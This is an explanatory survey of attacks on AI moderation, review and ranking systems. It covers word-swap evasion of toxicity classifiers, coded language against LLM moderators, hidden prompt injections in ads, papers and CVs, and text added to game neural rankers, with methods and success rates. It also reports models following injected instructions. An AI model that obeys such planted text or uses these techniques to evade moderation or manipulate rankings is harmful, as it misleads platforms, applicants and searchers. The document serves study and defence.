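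Fifty queries is a realistic limit, but TREPAT received the classifier's numerical score after each one. When a platform rejects a post, the user normally learns only that it was rejected. Przybyła and colleagues deliberately provided the score because they wanted the tool to be useful to the services that run classifiers, not to attackers. Without it, the beam search couldn't rank blocked versions by how close they were to passing. The success rates for separate changes are therefore probably higher than an ordinary user would achieve.

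### Abusive comments

The first attacks on abusive-language classifiers used edits that anyone could make by hand. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues tried to deceive Perspective, a Google service that rates how toxic a comment is, by misspelling abusive words and putting punctuation between their letters. When Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues introduced their own attack, ToxicTrap, in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024), they knew of no other published attack on a toxicity classifier.

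ToxicTrap automates the search for a rewording that passes. It ranks the words in a comment, usually by replacing each one with a marker for an unknown word instead of deleting it. It then tries misspellings as well as synonyms, and requires each new word to be the same part of speech as the old one. Some toxicity classifiers give a comment several labels at once, such as "insult" and "threat". Against these classifiers, the attack must remove all of those labels and get the comment labeled harmless.

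Against a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, ToxicTrap succeeded on 99.3% of the abusive comments that the classifier had caught. It used an average of 48 queries and changed about 7% of the words. With synonyms alone it succeeded on 96.8%, so misspellings added little. The attack was less effective against a classifier trained on tweets, where it succeeded 72.2% of the time and changed 19% of the words. A beam search raised that success rate to 90.1% but needed 442 queries, compared with 48 for the greedy search. Greedy search is popular because it finds most of the successful edits with far fewer queries.

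To test transfer, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024), in *TaeBench*, ran 25 attacks, most of them versions of ToxicTrap, on three models of their own. They then submitted the best of the altered texts to four moderation tools. They also altered some harmless comments to make classifiers flag them by mistake. The results for Wikipedia comments were:

| Moderation tool | Altered abusive comments missed | Altered harmless comments flagged |
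|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5 | 8.9% | 60.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 21.7% | 33.4% |
| Detoxify | 36.2% | 81.3% |
| Llama Guard | 77.2% | 3.5% |

NeMo Guardrails missed the fewest abusive comments, but it also flagged most of the harmless ones. A platform that chose it because it is hard to evade might block many honest users, although people rarely write comments as awkward as these by accident.

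Much of Llama Guard's 77.2% may have nothing to do with the alterations, because the tool might have passed many of the original comments too. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tested its successor, Llama Guard 2, on a similar collection of comments. The newer model recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic ones, because its rules don't cover ordinary rudeness.

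Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked Llama Guard 2 directly, using its weights, and changed its decision on 80.5% of machine-written statements about minority groups. Edits they had optimised on BERT and its close relative RoBERTa transferred to Llama Guard 2 in only 1.8% to 14.6% of cases. A poster who has only a small downloaded model to practise on is therefore much less likely to succeed than the 80.5% figure suggests.

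### Whether the altered post still means the same

In one BODEGA example, the classifier labelled a sentence praising the Trump administration's firmness towards Russia as containing propaganda, with 94.8% confidence. After 26 attempts, BERT-ATTACK changed the opening "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left", and the label switched to "no propaganda" with 54.7% confidence. Przybyła and colleagues consider this a good attack with a small change in meaning. But the new word changes the logic of the sentence by making the hysteria a reason for the praise. The sentence still praises the administration, though, which is probably all a propagandist would care about.

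BODEGA also reports a manual check of the 20 highest-scoring results in each task, all of them attacks by BERT-ATTACK on the small neural network. Of these 80 altered texts, 66 kept enough of their meaning for the original label to apply. These were the best results against the weakest classifier, so successful attacks in general probably preserved meaning less often. The message survived in 19 of the 20 news articles, because an article makes its point many times and one wrong word need not change it. In the fact-checking task, five of the 20 attacks changed the meaning too much for the original label to apply. One changed a film's release year from 1986 to 1987, which made the claim false, so a classifier would have been right to change its verdict.

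Two linguists compared texts altered by TREPAT with those altered by the strongest rival attack, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they judged TREPAT's text closer in meaning to the original 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. They were more divided about which text sounded more natural, and in the fact-checking task they preferred the rival's. These figures don't show how many of the attacks would have been usable, because even the closer of two altered texts may have lost something essential. Language models also tended to replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms that didn't suit the post.

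An attack that rewords an abusive comment can fail by removing the abuse. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, "We have incompetent idiots running Seattle" became "We have capable geeks running Seattle", which the classifier correctly passed. The search program counted this as a success because it checked only the classifier's decision and a measure of similarity. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts, so such a measure can rate them as similar.

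Their 25 attacks produced 936,742 altered texts, of which they kept 264,672, or 28%. Nearly half of the original collection were duplicates, so the discarded 72% were not all invalid. A better estimate of validity comes from human reviewers, who judged 88.5% of a random sample of 200 from the full collection to be still toxic and 79.6% to be something a person might plausibly write. About one in nine had therefore lost the abuse the classifier was supposed to detect, which would be roughly 107,000 texts in the full collection.

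The automatic filters that Zhu and colleagues used to clean up the collection were unreliable. The final filter removed 137,110 texts for not being toxic enough. Judging by samples checked by humans before and after that step, only around 33,000 of those had lost their toxicity. This estimate is rough because the samples were small, but the filter evidently removed many successful attacks along with the failures. About 6% of the texts it kept were not toxic.

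### Unequal protection for different groups

Attackers might find it easier to get abuse past a classifier when it targets groups whose names and vocabulary are rarer in the training data. Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for differences in vulnerability across 20 groups in human-written comments and 13 in machine-written statements. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on each collection, then attacked the four resulting classifiers with full access to the weights, using gradients to choose replacement words. The attack changed the BERT classifiers' decisions on 67.9% of the human-written comments and 69.1% of the machine-written statements. For RoBERTa, the figures were 32.6% and 60.8%.

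The paper's claim that these attacks reduce accuracy to nearly zero appears to cover only texts on which the attack had already succeeded, since two-thirds of the attacks on one classifier failed. Most of the successes on human-written comments also involved harmless comments, not toxic ones evading moderation. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments were toxic, and the attack on BERT succeeded 5,026 times, so at least 4,443 of those successes must have altered a harmless comment. The results are therefore more informative about getting harmless comments flagged than about getting abuse published.

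Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested a possible repair, and its effect differed between groups. They switched off the two attention heads (small components that relate words to one another) that contributed most to the errors, and measured how much accuracy returned. For BERT on human-written comments, accuracy rose by 49.7 percentage points for comments mentioning Black people, 57.5 for White people and 90.0 for Hindus. For machine-written statements, it rose by 40.6 points for Native Americans but only 9.8 for Chinese people.

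These differences suggest that one repair could protect some groups much better than others. They don't establish which groups were easier to attack, because accuracy was close to zero for every group by construction. Establishing that would require the attack's success rate for each group, counting only abusive texts. The most extreme values also rest on very little data, because Hindus and several other groups had fewer than 30 altered comments each.

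### Coded language among ordinary users

Ordinary users also reword posts to get them past moderation, generally without a classifier score or a search program. Suppose a forum for kettle collectors bans any mention of a rival shop. Members start calling it "the seaside place", and within a few weeks everybody knows what they mean. A program that looks for synonyms would never have suggested the phrase, and one that measures similarity would probably have rejected it, because only the members' agreement connects the phrase to the shop's name.

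A program can reword a post by substituting words that any reader will understand immediately, but it finds them by exploiting one classifier's quirks, so they may not work on another. Coded language can get past many classifiers at once until their operators learn it. But only people who already know the code can understand it, so it suits a group of regulars better than an advertiser trying to reach strangers.

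Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, combined the two. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, collected 5,002 Chinese posts that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. Moderation experts wrote down what each post really meant and how its author had disguised it. The researchers then sorted the posts into 229 clusters with similar meanings and disguises.

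For each cluster, a language model writes a general strategy for rewording the posts and applies it to them. The moderator under test decides which new versions to block, and the language model judges how recognisable the harmful meaning still is. The language model then studies the failures and proposes a better strategy, which replaces the old one only if the cluster's overall score improves. This continues for 12 rounds. The attacker doesn't need a numerical score from the moderator, because they can tell whether a strategy is improving from yes-or-no decisions on the 22 posts. Testing every post in every round would take about 260 submissions, which might be too many for a single account to make undetected, but a group of accounts could share them.

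After 12 rounds, an average of 80.3% of the reworded posts got past seven large language models with their meaning still recognisable. The rate was about 73% for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 88.8% for GLM 5.1, the weakest. Abuse got through least often, at 62.5%, while advertising and attempts to divert traffic got through 82.2% of the time. GPT-5.5 let through 46.8% of the abuse but 97.7% of the posts about gambling and fraud.

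These rates probably overstate how often rewording would work on a typical post, since every original post had already got past a real moderation system. The language model that rewrote the posts also judged whether they had kept their meaning. When people checked a sample of the posts that had passed moderation, they agreed with 83.8% of the model's judgements that the meaning was kept, so about one in six of the counted successes may not have been recognisably harmful. Jian and colleagues still regard their results as a lower bound, because the model missed a harmful meaning more often than it reported one that wasn't there.

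They also trained three smaller models on real moderation data from platforms. The success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% against one model and rose slightly against the other two, although such training might be expected to help with disguises that users had already invented.

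## Instructions addressed to automated reviewers

When the reviewer is a language model rather than a conventional classifier, a poster can also try telling it what to decide. The toy spam filter in the last section would only add the weights of the three words "approve this message" to its total.

A language model receives the platform's rules and the submitted text together, and generates its verdict as a continuation of both. Suppose a shop instructs the model to reject reviews of a kettle by people who never bought it. A dishonest reviewer could use prompt injection, including a sentence in the review that looks like another of the shop's rules. Only the sentence's wording and position indicate who wrote it, so the model may treat it as the shop's and apply it to the review.

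Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, trace the weakness to the way developers build these applications. They combine their own instructions with other people's text, and nothing reliably preserves the boundary between the two. A developer can label the submitted text as untrusted, but the label is also just text, and the model may ignore it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this isn't a problem that engineers can solve once and leave behind. (A later section covers the partial defences.)

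*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) contrasts prompt injection in hiring with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to write something forbidden. An injected instruction can produce an ordinary answer, such as "approved" or "8 out of 10", so the output may give no sign that anything went wrong.

The attack also takes little effort, because anyone can write an instruction in plain language without access to the model, whereas a greedy search for replacement words can take dozens or hundreds of queries. But an attacker who gets no feedback doesn't learn whether the instruction worked, and a researcher who later finds it on a page can tell only that somebody tried. A laboratory test can show that a model would follow the instruction, but only evidence from a working system can show that the system did follow it.

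### Advertisements

In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The scammers had also added text, hidden from human visitors, instructing any AI system that reviewed the advertisement to approve it. They made 24 separate attempts on the page, apparently so that some would get through if a security tool caught the others.

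Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes an attempt to manipulate AI advertisement review as the first reported case of its kind. Unit 42 calls the case a "bypass" in the heading but says in the text that it knew of no confirmed success against a deployed reviewer. It rated the case as high severity, but based its ratings on what the attacker wanted because defenders have little information about which techniques succeed.

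Even if a model had followed the instructions, the advertisement might not have been published, because a platform such as Google doesn't judge advertisements by their wording alone.

### Academic papers

Scientific conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers, and some reviewers give the papers to a chatbot even where the rules forbid it. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal publication) with hidden text asking for a favourable review. The preprints came from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to Nair's *Prompt Injection in Academic Papers* (2026).

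*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) sorts papers with hidden prompts by what the prompts requested. Ten papers requested only a positive review, three requested a recommendation to accept, and another three specified points for the review to make. One author planned to withdraw the affected paper, while another defended the hidden text as a legitimate test of whether reviewers were following the rules.

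These requests may have had no effect. In *Publish to Perish* (2025), Collu and colleagues tested some of them on two papers. The model still listed weaknesses despite being told not to, and it gave the papers average ratings of 8.7 and 8. It was already very positive about both without the hidden text, so the ratings had little room to rise.

The researchers then wrote more careful instructions of their own and tested them on four commercial models, using 26 papers rejected by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. According to the summary in *ChatGPT* (2025), a later paper on AI-written reviews, the new instructions could reliably change a review's tone. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), Keuper compares reviews of clean and altered papers, using 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2024, and reports a high risk of manipulation. In both studies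 the researchers themselves gave the papers to the models, so the results affected no real decisions about papers.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) responded in July 2025 with a statement that called hidden requests for a favourable review scientific misconduct, even though its reviewers weren't allowed to use language models (quoted in Willison, 2025). The organisers compared such a request to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. They accepted hidden text meant to detect reviewers who used a model. A request for praise is a poor way to detect them, because a reviewer who didn't use one may also praise the paper.

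ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* now forbids any attempt at prompt injection by authors, and ICML warned before its 2026 conference that it might reject offenders' papers without review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers then used the technique themselves, hiding an instruction in every submitted paper that told a model to include two particular phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which gives over 14 billion possible pairs, so a human reviewer would almost never use the right two by chance.

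The organisers caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. A person checked every case. The organisers rejected 497 papers because the person their authors had designated as a reviewer had broken the agreement.

This is the clearest evidence that injected text works in real use. Hundreds of times, a model followed an instruction its user had not written, and the user submitted the result, apparently without noticing. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models complied more than 80% of the time. The rate during the actual review period is unknown, because some reviewers may have used a model that ignored the instruction, or edited the phrases out. The instruction was also easy to follow, since including two harmless phrases doesn't conflict with writing a review, and getting a model to praise a bad paper could be much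 harder.

The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also planted hidden instructions in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, noticed one after converting a paper to another file format. He rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the text, but changed his mind after finding the same thing in a second paper. The organisers said they were telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the authors, but a reviewer who never raised it with them might still do so. Auer also objected to treating reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, said researchers there had overwhelmingly supported it.

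### Job applications

In *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, the security researcher Schneier (2025) called the hidden requests for praise an obvious extension of a trick job applicants were already using on CVs. He thought the first example dated from early 2023, when the AI researcher Mark Riedl, who was not applying for a job, got Microsoft's Bing, a deployed system, to describe him as an expert on time travel.

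Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs held by the recruitment company hireEZ. Their detector flagged 2,030, about 1%, for text that a computer could extract but a person could not easily see. They call all of this prompt injection, but over 90% of the flagged CVs contained only extra material, such as lists of skills, with no instruction to a model. Based on the percentages they report, only about 140 CVs contained an instruction, or roughly one in 1,400. Applicants were already hiding keywords such as skills in 2019, before language models were common in recruitment, presumably to influence keyword searches.

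Both figures are approximate. Manual checks of samples of the flagged CVs showed that about 14% were false alarms. The researchers nevertheless consider 1% a lower limit, because the detector may also have missed some cases. They inspected 100 CVs that had passed and found no hidden text, but a sample of that size would contain none more than a third of the time even if 1% of the CVs that passed had hidden text.

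In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues report a noticeable rise over the past one to two years. In the collection covering the longest period, the rate was 0.6% to 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. They suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned about the practice. They had no record of which applicants succeeded, so they couldn't tell whether any of the hidden text had helped.

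Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured the effect with invented CVs. They asked two models to rank ten applicants for an IT support job, and added one sentence to a single CV. The sentence either praised the candidate or instructed the model to rate the candidate above everyone else. In one version of the test, all ten applicants had the same experience, and in the other, five had ten years of experience and five had five. The table shows how many places the altered CV gained on average.

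| Model | Added sentence | All equally experienced | Mixed group, ten years | Mixed group, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instruction | 4.1 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instruction | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Ten equal candidates have an average starting rank of 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore ranked the altered CV at or very near the top almost every time. When the candidates were equal, praise worked as well on this model as an instruction. The model may have treated a flattering claim as evidence about the candidate, which is a different weakness from following an untrusted instruction. GPT-4o-mini mostly disregarded the praise but often followed the instruction.

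Baxi and colleagues understate the result for DeepSeek-V3.2 with an instruction as the adversarial text when they conclude that weaker candidates can occasionally outrank stronger ones. Five candidates out of ten can't average lower than eighth place, so a gain of 6.5 places means that the less experienced candidates finished at about 1.5 on average, ahead of nearly everyone with twice their experience.

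The advantage shrank as more applicants added the same sentence. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equal candidates, it almost disappeared once about 80% of them had added it. An applicant therefore gains most when the practice is rare, as it was in the hireEZ collection.

The experiment covered one job, one set of instructions to the model and ten candidates, and measured quality only by years of experience. Baxi and colleagues accept that the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. They also didn't model who would get an interview, and a rise from ninth to fifth doesn't help a candidate if the employer interviews three people. *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for CV screening, counts an attack as successful only if it changes the screening outcome, but it also uses invented CVs.

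### The open web

Khodayari and colleagues looked for injected instructions in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, then used manual review to exclude harmless matches such as articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The true number is probably higher, because a phrase search misses unusual wording and other languages.

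Few of the instructions were addressed to reviewers. Two more sources brought the total to 15,387, of which 502 demanded positive reviews and 48 promoted a job candidate. (A later section covers instructions meant to win product recommendations.) Many others came from site owners who wanted to stop AI systems from copying their content or to identify automated visitors. Most CVs and advertisements awaiting approval don't appear on public pages, so these counts can't be used to estimate how many applicants or advertisers try the technique.

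The researchers tested 100 of the instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8.0%, for small models that received plain text. Larger models and closed models followed them 2.4% to 3.4% of the time in that format. Across all formats, the rate for closed models was 0.6%. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that shows which parts were hidden, so an injected instruction looks like ordinary content. In six runs, the model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it.

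These rates are far below the 80% that ICML's organisers measured, probably because the instructions were different. ICML asked for two phrases that would fit any review, whereas 99% of the instructions on the web told the model to abandon its task, often for something absurd such as listing random numbers. A test based on summaries also can't show how often a model that screens advertisements would obey an instruction to approve one.

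In April 2026, Google published the results of a similar search of several Common Crawl editions, each containing two to three billion pages. It found mostly pranks, experiments, attempts at promotion and notices meant to keep AI systems away. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no total, so the increase could represent very few pages. AI News' *Google warns malicious web pages poisoning AI agents* (2026) claimed that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents, but Google hadn't reported any agent following the instructions on the pages it examined.

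The security company Forcepoint published its findings the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same wording on several sites and took it as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the instructions. This reuse doesn't have to mean a campaign, because about 81% of the instructions in Common Crawl came from the sites' own operators, and one operator can put the same line on hundreds of pages.

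## Raising an item in models that score each text separately

A relevance model can't follow injected instructions, so an attacker who wants to rank a document higher has to add or change text to raise its score.

Added text can raise an item's rank without making the item any better, because the model measures resemblance to the query, not usefulness to the searcher. Suppose someone searches for "quiet kettle for a small kitchen", and a merchant adds this sentence to a listing: "People with a small kitchen often wonder how quiet a kettle should be." The sentence gives no information about the merchant's kettle, which may be loud, but it shares the query's subject and most of its words. In *Datasets for Supervised Adversarial Attacks on Neural Rankers*, Khosrojerdi, Bigdeli and colleagues use the term "indirect relevance" for added text that improves the ranking without addressing the query.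 They use the idea to distinguish manipulation from honest additions, such as the kettle's noise level in decibels.

### Training a surrogate on observed rankings

The order of the search results is enough to train a surrogate model, even without the scores, because every pair of results is a training example in which the higher document counts as the more relevant one. A page of ten results gives 45 pairs. A common training objective is the hinge loss:

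$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - s(q,d^+) + s(q,d^-)\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the query, $d^+$ is the document that ranked higher, $d^-$ is the one that ranked lower, and $s$ is the surrogate's score. The loss is zero once the surrogate scores $d^+$ at least 1 point above $d^-$. If it gives the kettle ranked first 0.4 and the kettle ranked third 0.9, the loss is 1.5, and training moves the two scores towards the right order.

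The surrogate's quality depends on how many rankings the attacker can collect. Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, trained three surrogates for MiniLM, a small pointwise reranker. They used MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million short passages with search queries. One surrogate was trained on MiniLM's rankings for 6,837 queries, and its top ten results overlapped with MiniLM's by 73%. Another was trained on rankings for only 200 queries and overlapped by 41%. The third was trained on a different public dataset, without any of MiniLM's rankings, and overlapped by 27%, hardly better than the 23% for BM25, a keyword-matching formula that needs no training.

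### Swapping one word at a time

The surrogate's weights are in the attacker's hands, so the attacker can compute gradients on it. HotFlip, a method from 2018 that Tamber and colleagues apply to relevance models, uses them to estimate how much the score would rise if one token replaced another:

$$\Delta s \approx (\mathbf{e}_{w'} - \mathbf{e}_{w})^{\top}\, \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\, s(q,d)$$

- $\Delta s$ is the estimated change in the score $s(q,d)$ of document $d$ for query $q$.
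- $w$ is the token now at position $i$ in the document, and $w'$ is the candidate to replace it.
- $\mathbf{e}_{w}$ and $\mathbf{e}_{w'}$ are the embeddings of those tokens, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model.
- $\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} s(q,d)$ is the gradient. It gives the rate at which the score changes as each number in the embedding at position $i$ changes.
- $\top$ means that the two lists are multiplied number by number and the results added up.

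Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the gradient at one position is (0.4, −0.1), the embedding of the current token "jug" is (0.2, 0.5) and that of the candidate "kettle" is (0.9, 0.3). Subtracting "jug" from "kettle" gives (0.7, −0.2), so the estimated gain from the swap is 0.7 × 0.4 + (−0.2) × (−0.1) = 0.30. One gradient calculation covers every position, so for a listing of 60 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, it gives estimates for 1.8 million swaps.

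The formula is only approximate because it assumes the score changes in a straight line, and swapping a word is a large enough change for the score to curve away from that line. The attacker therefore still has to test the most promising swaps on the surrogate. Tamber and colleagues kept 16 versions of a text in each round and tried 16 changes to each, so their limit of 512 rounds allowed about 131,000 scorings, which require only computing time on a surrogate.

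*PRADA* (2022) combines a surrogate with the word-by-word synonym replacement used against moderation classifiers, but first computes what change to each important word's embedding would help raise the item. It limits how many words can change and how many synonyms it tries for each, and requires a minimum similarity in meaning.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on documents that MiniLM had ranked between 51st and 100th. Even with the best surrogate, only 3.5% reached the top ten. The text also became much less natural. Its perplexity, which measures how hard it is for a language model to predict each next word, rose from 37 to 94. The gain was probably small because the attack uses synonyms, which keep the document on its original subject and so can't add much that the query mentions and the document doesn't.

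Brittle-BERT, an attack without that restriction, puts up to 12 tokens of any kind at the start of the document. It got 81% of the same documents into the top ten, but its perplexity was even higher, at 108. A shopper or a simple filter could detect such text.

### Adding a fluent sentence

IDEM, the attack that Chen and colleagues proposed, leaves the original wording alone and adds one sentence. It gives the query and the document to BART, a language model trained to fill gaps, with a gap between them. BART writes up to 500 sentences that could connect the two, none longer than 12 words. IDEM then tries each sentence at every possible place in the document and picks the combination with the highest value of

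$$\alpha \times \text{coherence} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{relevance}.$$

Coherence is another model's estimate of how naturally the sentence follows from its neighbours, and relevance is the surrogate's score. Both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a higher weight $\alpha$ favours coherence. Suppose one sentence has a coherence of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.6, while another has 0.4 and 0.95. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the first scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.675. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, which the researchers used for documents at the very bottom of the ranking, the second scores higher, by 0.895 to 0.63.

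The surrogate is only used to choose among texts that BART generates, so a poor surrogate weakens this attack less than it would weaken a gradient attack. The table shows the share of documents ranked 51 to 100 that reached MiniLM's top ten, grouped by the data used to train the surrogate.

| Attack | MiniLM's rankings for 6,837 queries | MiniLM's rankings for 200 queries | A different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
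| PRADA (synonyms) | 3.5% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Brittle-BERT (any tokens) | 81.3% | 33.2% | 43.4% |
| IDEM (one sentence) | 87.4% | 74.8% | 65.3% |

Chen and colleagues also tried a much cruder method that needs no surrogate, pasting the query at the start of each document, and it did about as well as IDEM. It put 86.9% of the documents in the top ten, and IDEM beat that only with the best surrogate, by half a percentage point. IDEM's main advantage is that people are less likely to notice the edit. When graduate students were asked whether documents looked normal or attacked, they judged 36% of those with the query pasted in to be normal, compared with 64% of IDEM's. But they judged only 69% of unaltered documents to be normal, and each figure is based on 32 documents, so the test can't show that IDEM's sentences are undetectable.

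CRAFT, a newer attack introduced in *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026), trains a language model to write such sentences. To make the training data, a language model receives a query, a document to promote and the five top-ranked documents. It proposes sentences, a program inserts them at different places, and MiniLM ranks the results. The language model is told which sentences worked best and tries again, for up to five rounds. The sentences may not contain the query or answer it, but each must include at least five key terms, or close equivalents, from the query and the leading documents.

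The researchers kept the sentences that had moved a document furthest and trained two other language models to imitate them. They then trained those models to favour successful sentences, using pairs of sentences the models had written, one that had lifted the document into the top ten and one that had narrowly failed. For documents ranked 51 to 100, this last stage raised the better model's rate of reaching the top ten from 25.6% to 44.5%.

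CRAFT's 44.5% came from a harder test than IDEM's 87.4%. Of the original 1,000 queries, 125 had produced no sentence good enough for the training data, and the researchers put all 125 in the test set of 200. IDEM reached 32.1% on the same test. On 200 queries from TREC Deep Learning 2019, a standard search benchmark, CRAFT reached 79.5% and IDEM 63.9%.

For these documents, CRAFT beat EMPRA, an earlier sentence-adding attack from some of the same researchers, by only one percentage point on the MS MARCO test, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its lead was clearer for the five documents at the bottom of each list of 1,000. CRAFT moved those up by an average of 940 places and got 22.2% of them into the top ten, compared with 12.2% for the best earlier attack. Bigdeli and colleagues did not compare CRAFT with simply pasting in the query, so it is unclear how much its training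 improves on that method, except in subtlety.

The CRAFT paper also describes the method as needing no access to the target model after training. But in its attack procedure, MiniLM scores every candidate sentence and the attacker keeps the best. The results against MiniLM therefore apply to an attacker who can keep querying the model. A merchant on a live search engine would have to publish each version and wait for the engine to process it again. Training also requires many rankings. With 40% of the training data, the weaker of the two models moved 11% of documents from places 51 to 100 into the top ten, compared with 37% with all the data.

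The position of the new sentence within the document also matters. Khosrojerdi and colleagues found that the beginning was the best position in 63% of documents ranked 51st to 100th. Of the documents where the beginning was best, 72.9% reached the top ten, compared with 22.4% of those where the best position was after the fourth sentence or later. This comparison exaggerates the effect of position, since the two figures come from different documents and some may have been harder to promote.

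### Hiding an unrelated message in a relevant page

An attacker can also start from a page that already ranks well and add a message unrelated to the query. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) copied the passage that each model ranked highest for a query and added a random sentence from elsewhere in MS MARCO. With the sentence at the end, the copy ranked in the top five between 54% and 97% of the time, depending on the model. It ranked first at most 23% of the time, but to do so it had to outrank the unaltered original.

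An attacker can generate relevant text instead of copying it from someone else. When GPT-4o wrote a relevant passage of about 100 words and the researchers put a random sentence at its start, the combined text ranked first for 15% to 54% of queries. Larger models were not consistently harder to fool. In most of the search models, hateful sentences did no worse than random ones, and several models ranked them slightly higher. These models measure relevance, so a moderation classifier should filter out hateful material.

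Some of these results are less alarming than they sound, because the page may still be what the searcher wanted. If a page properly explains how to descale a kettle and also promotes a brand of tea, ranking it highly isn't clearly a mistake. The problem is more serious when the added sentence is a scam or a false claim about a rival, because the useful text gives it a higher rank than it could have reached alone.

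### Transfer to other rankers

An added sentence that exploited a quirk of MiniLM would have little effect on another model. Bigdeli and colleagues tested their sentences on three more models that score each document separately. The table gives the share of documents that the better version of CRAFT got into the top ten. "Middle" means documents that MiniLM had ranked between 51st and 100th, and "bottom" means the last five of 1,000.

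| Ranker | MS MARCO, middle | MS MARCO, bottom | TREC 2019, middle | TREC 2019, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 44.5% | 22.2% | 79.5% | 56.9% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.1% | 23.5% | 72.3% | 52.6% |
| ELECTRA | 43.1% | 17.0% | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 27.6% | 4.6% | 53.7% | 26.5% |

The first three are close relatives. All are pointwise rerankers, and all trained on MS MARCO, so the good transfer between them is not very surprising. Qwen3-Embedding is a better test because it compares separate embeddings, like a dense retriever. Transfer to it was much weaker but far from negligible. (A model that reads the whole list at once was harder still to move, and the next section covers such models.)

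Sentences probably transfer better than odd tokens because they resemble the query in ways that any relevance model would detect. This also makes the attack hard to remove through training, since a model that ignored such resemblance would be bad at search.

### Keyword matching and keyword stuffing

BM25, which long predates neural rankers and remains in wide use, scores a document only by the query words it contains. Each query word adds

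$$\text{IDF} \times \frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\dfrac{\ell}{\bar{\ell}}\right)}$$

where $f$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, IDF is a weight that is larger for rarer words, $\ell$ is the document's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ control how quickly repetition stops paying and how much long documents lose. Typical values are 1.2 and 0.75.

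Most word swaps don't raise a text's score under this formula. Replacing "silent" with "noiseless" doesn't change the score for the query "quiet kettle", because neither word is in it. Replacing "quiet" with a synonym lowers the score. The strange tokens that gradient attacks find don't raise the score either, unless they are query words.

This method is weak because anyone can see which words to add. In a document of average length, one mention of a word adds 1.0 times its IDF weight to the score, two mentions add 1.38 times in total, and five add 1.77 times. The total never exceeds 2.2 times, however often the word appears, and the added length lowers the score slightly. Keyword stuffing, the repetition of likely search terms, therefore raises the score quickly at first and then has little further effect.

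The same trick works on neural models. Tamber and Lin put the query at the start of a random, unrelated passage. With BGE-large, a dense retriever, one copy of the query put the passage in the top five of the whole collection 1.4% of the time, and three copies did so 34% of the time. With MiniLM, the rate rose from 37% to 51%, but the passage had to beat only 100 candidates. The trick almost never worked on GPT-4o, which was asked to grade one passage at a time. However, GPT-4o often gave high grades to passages with unrelated sentences added, including full marks for 53% of relevant passages with a random sentence at the start.

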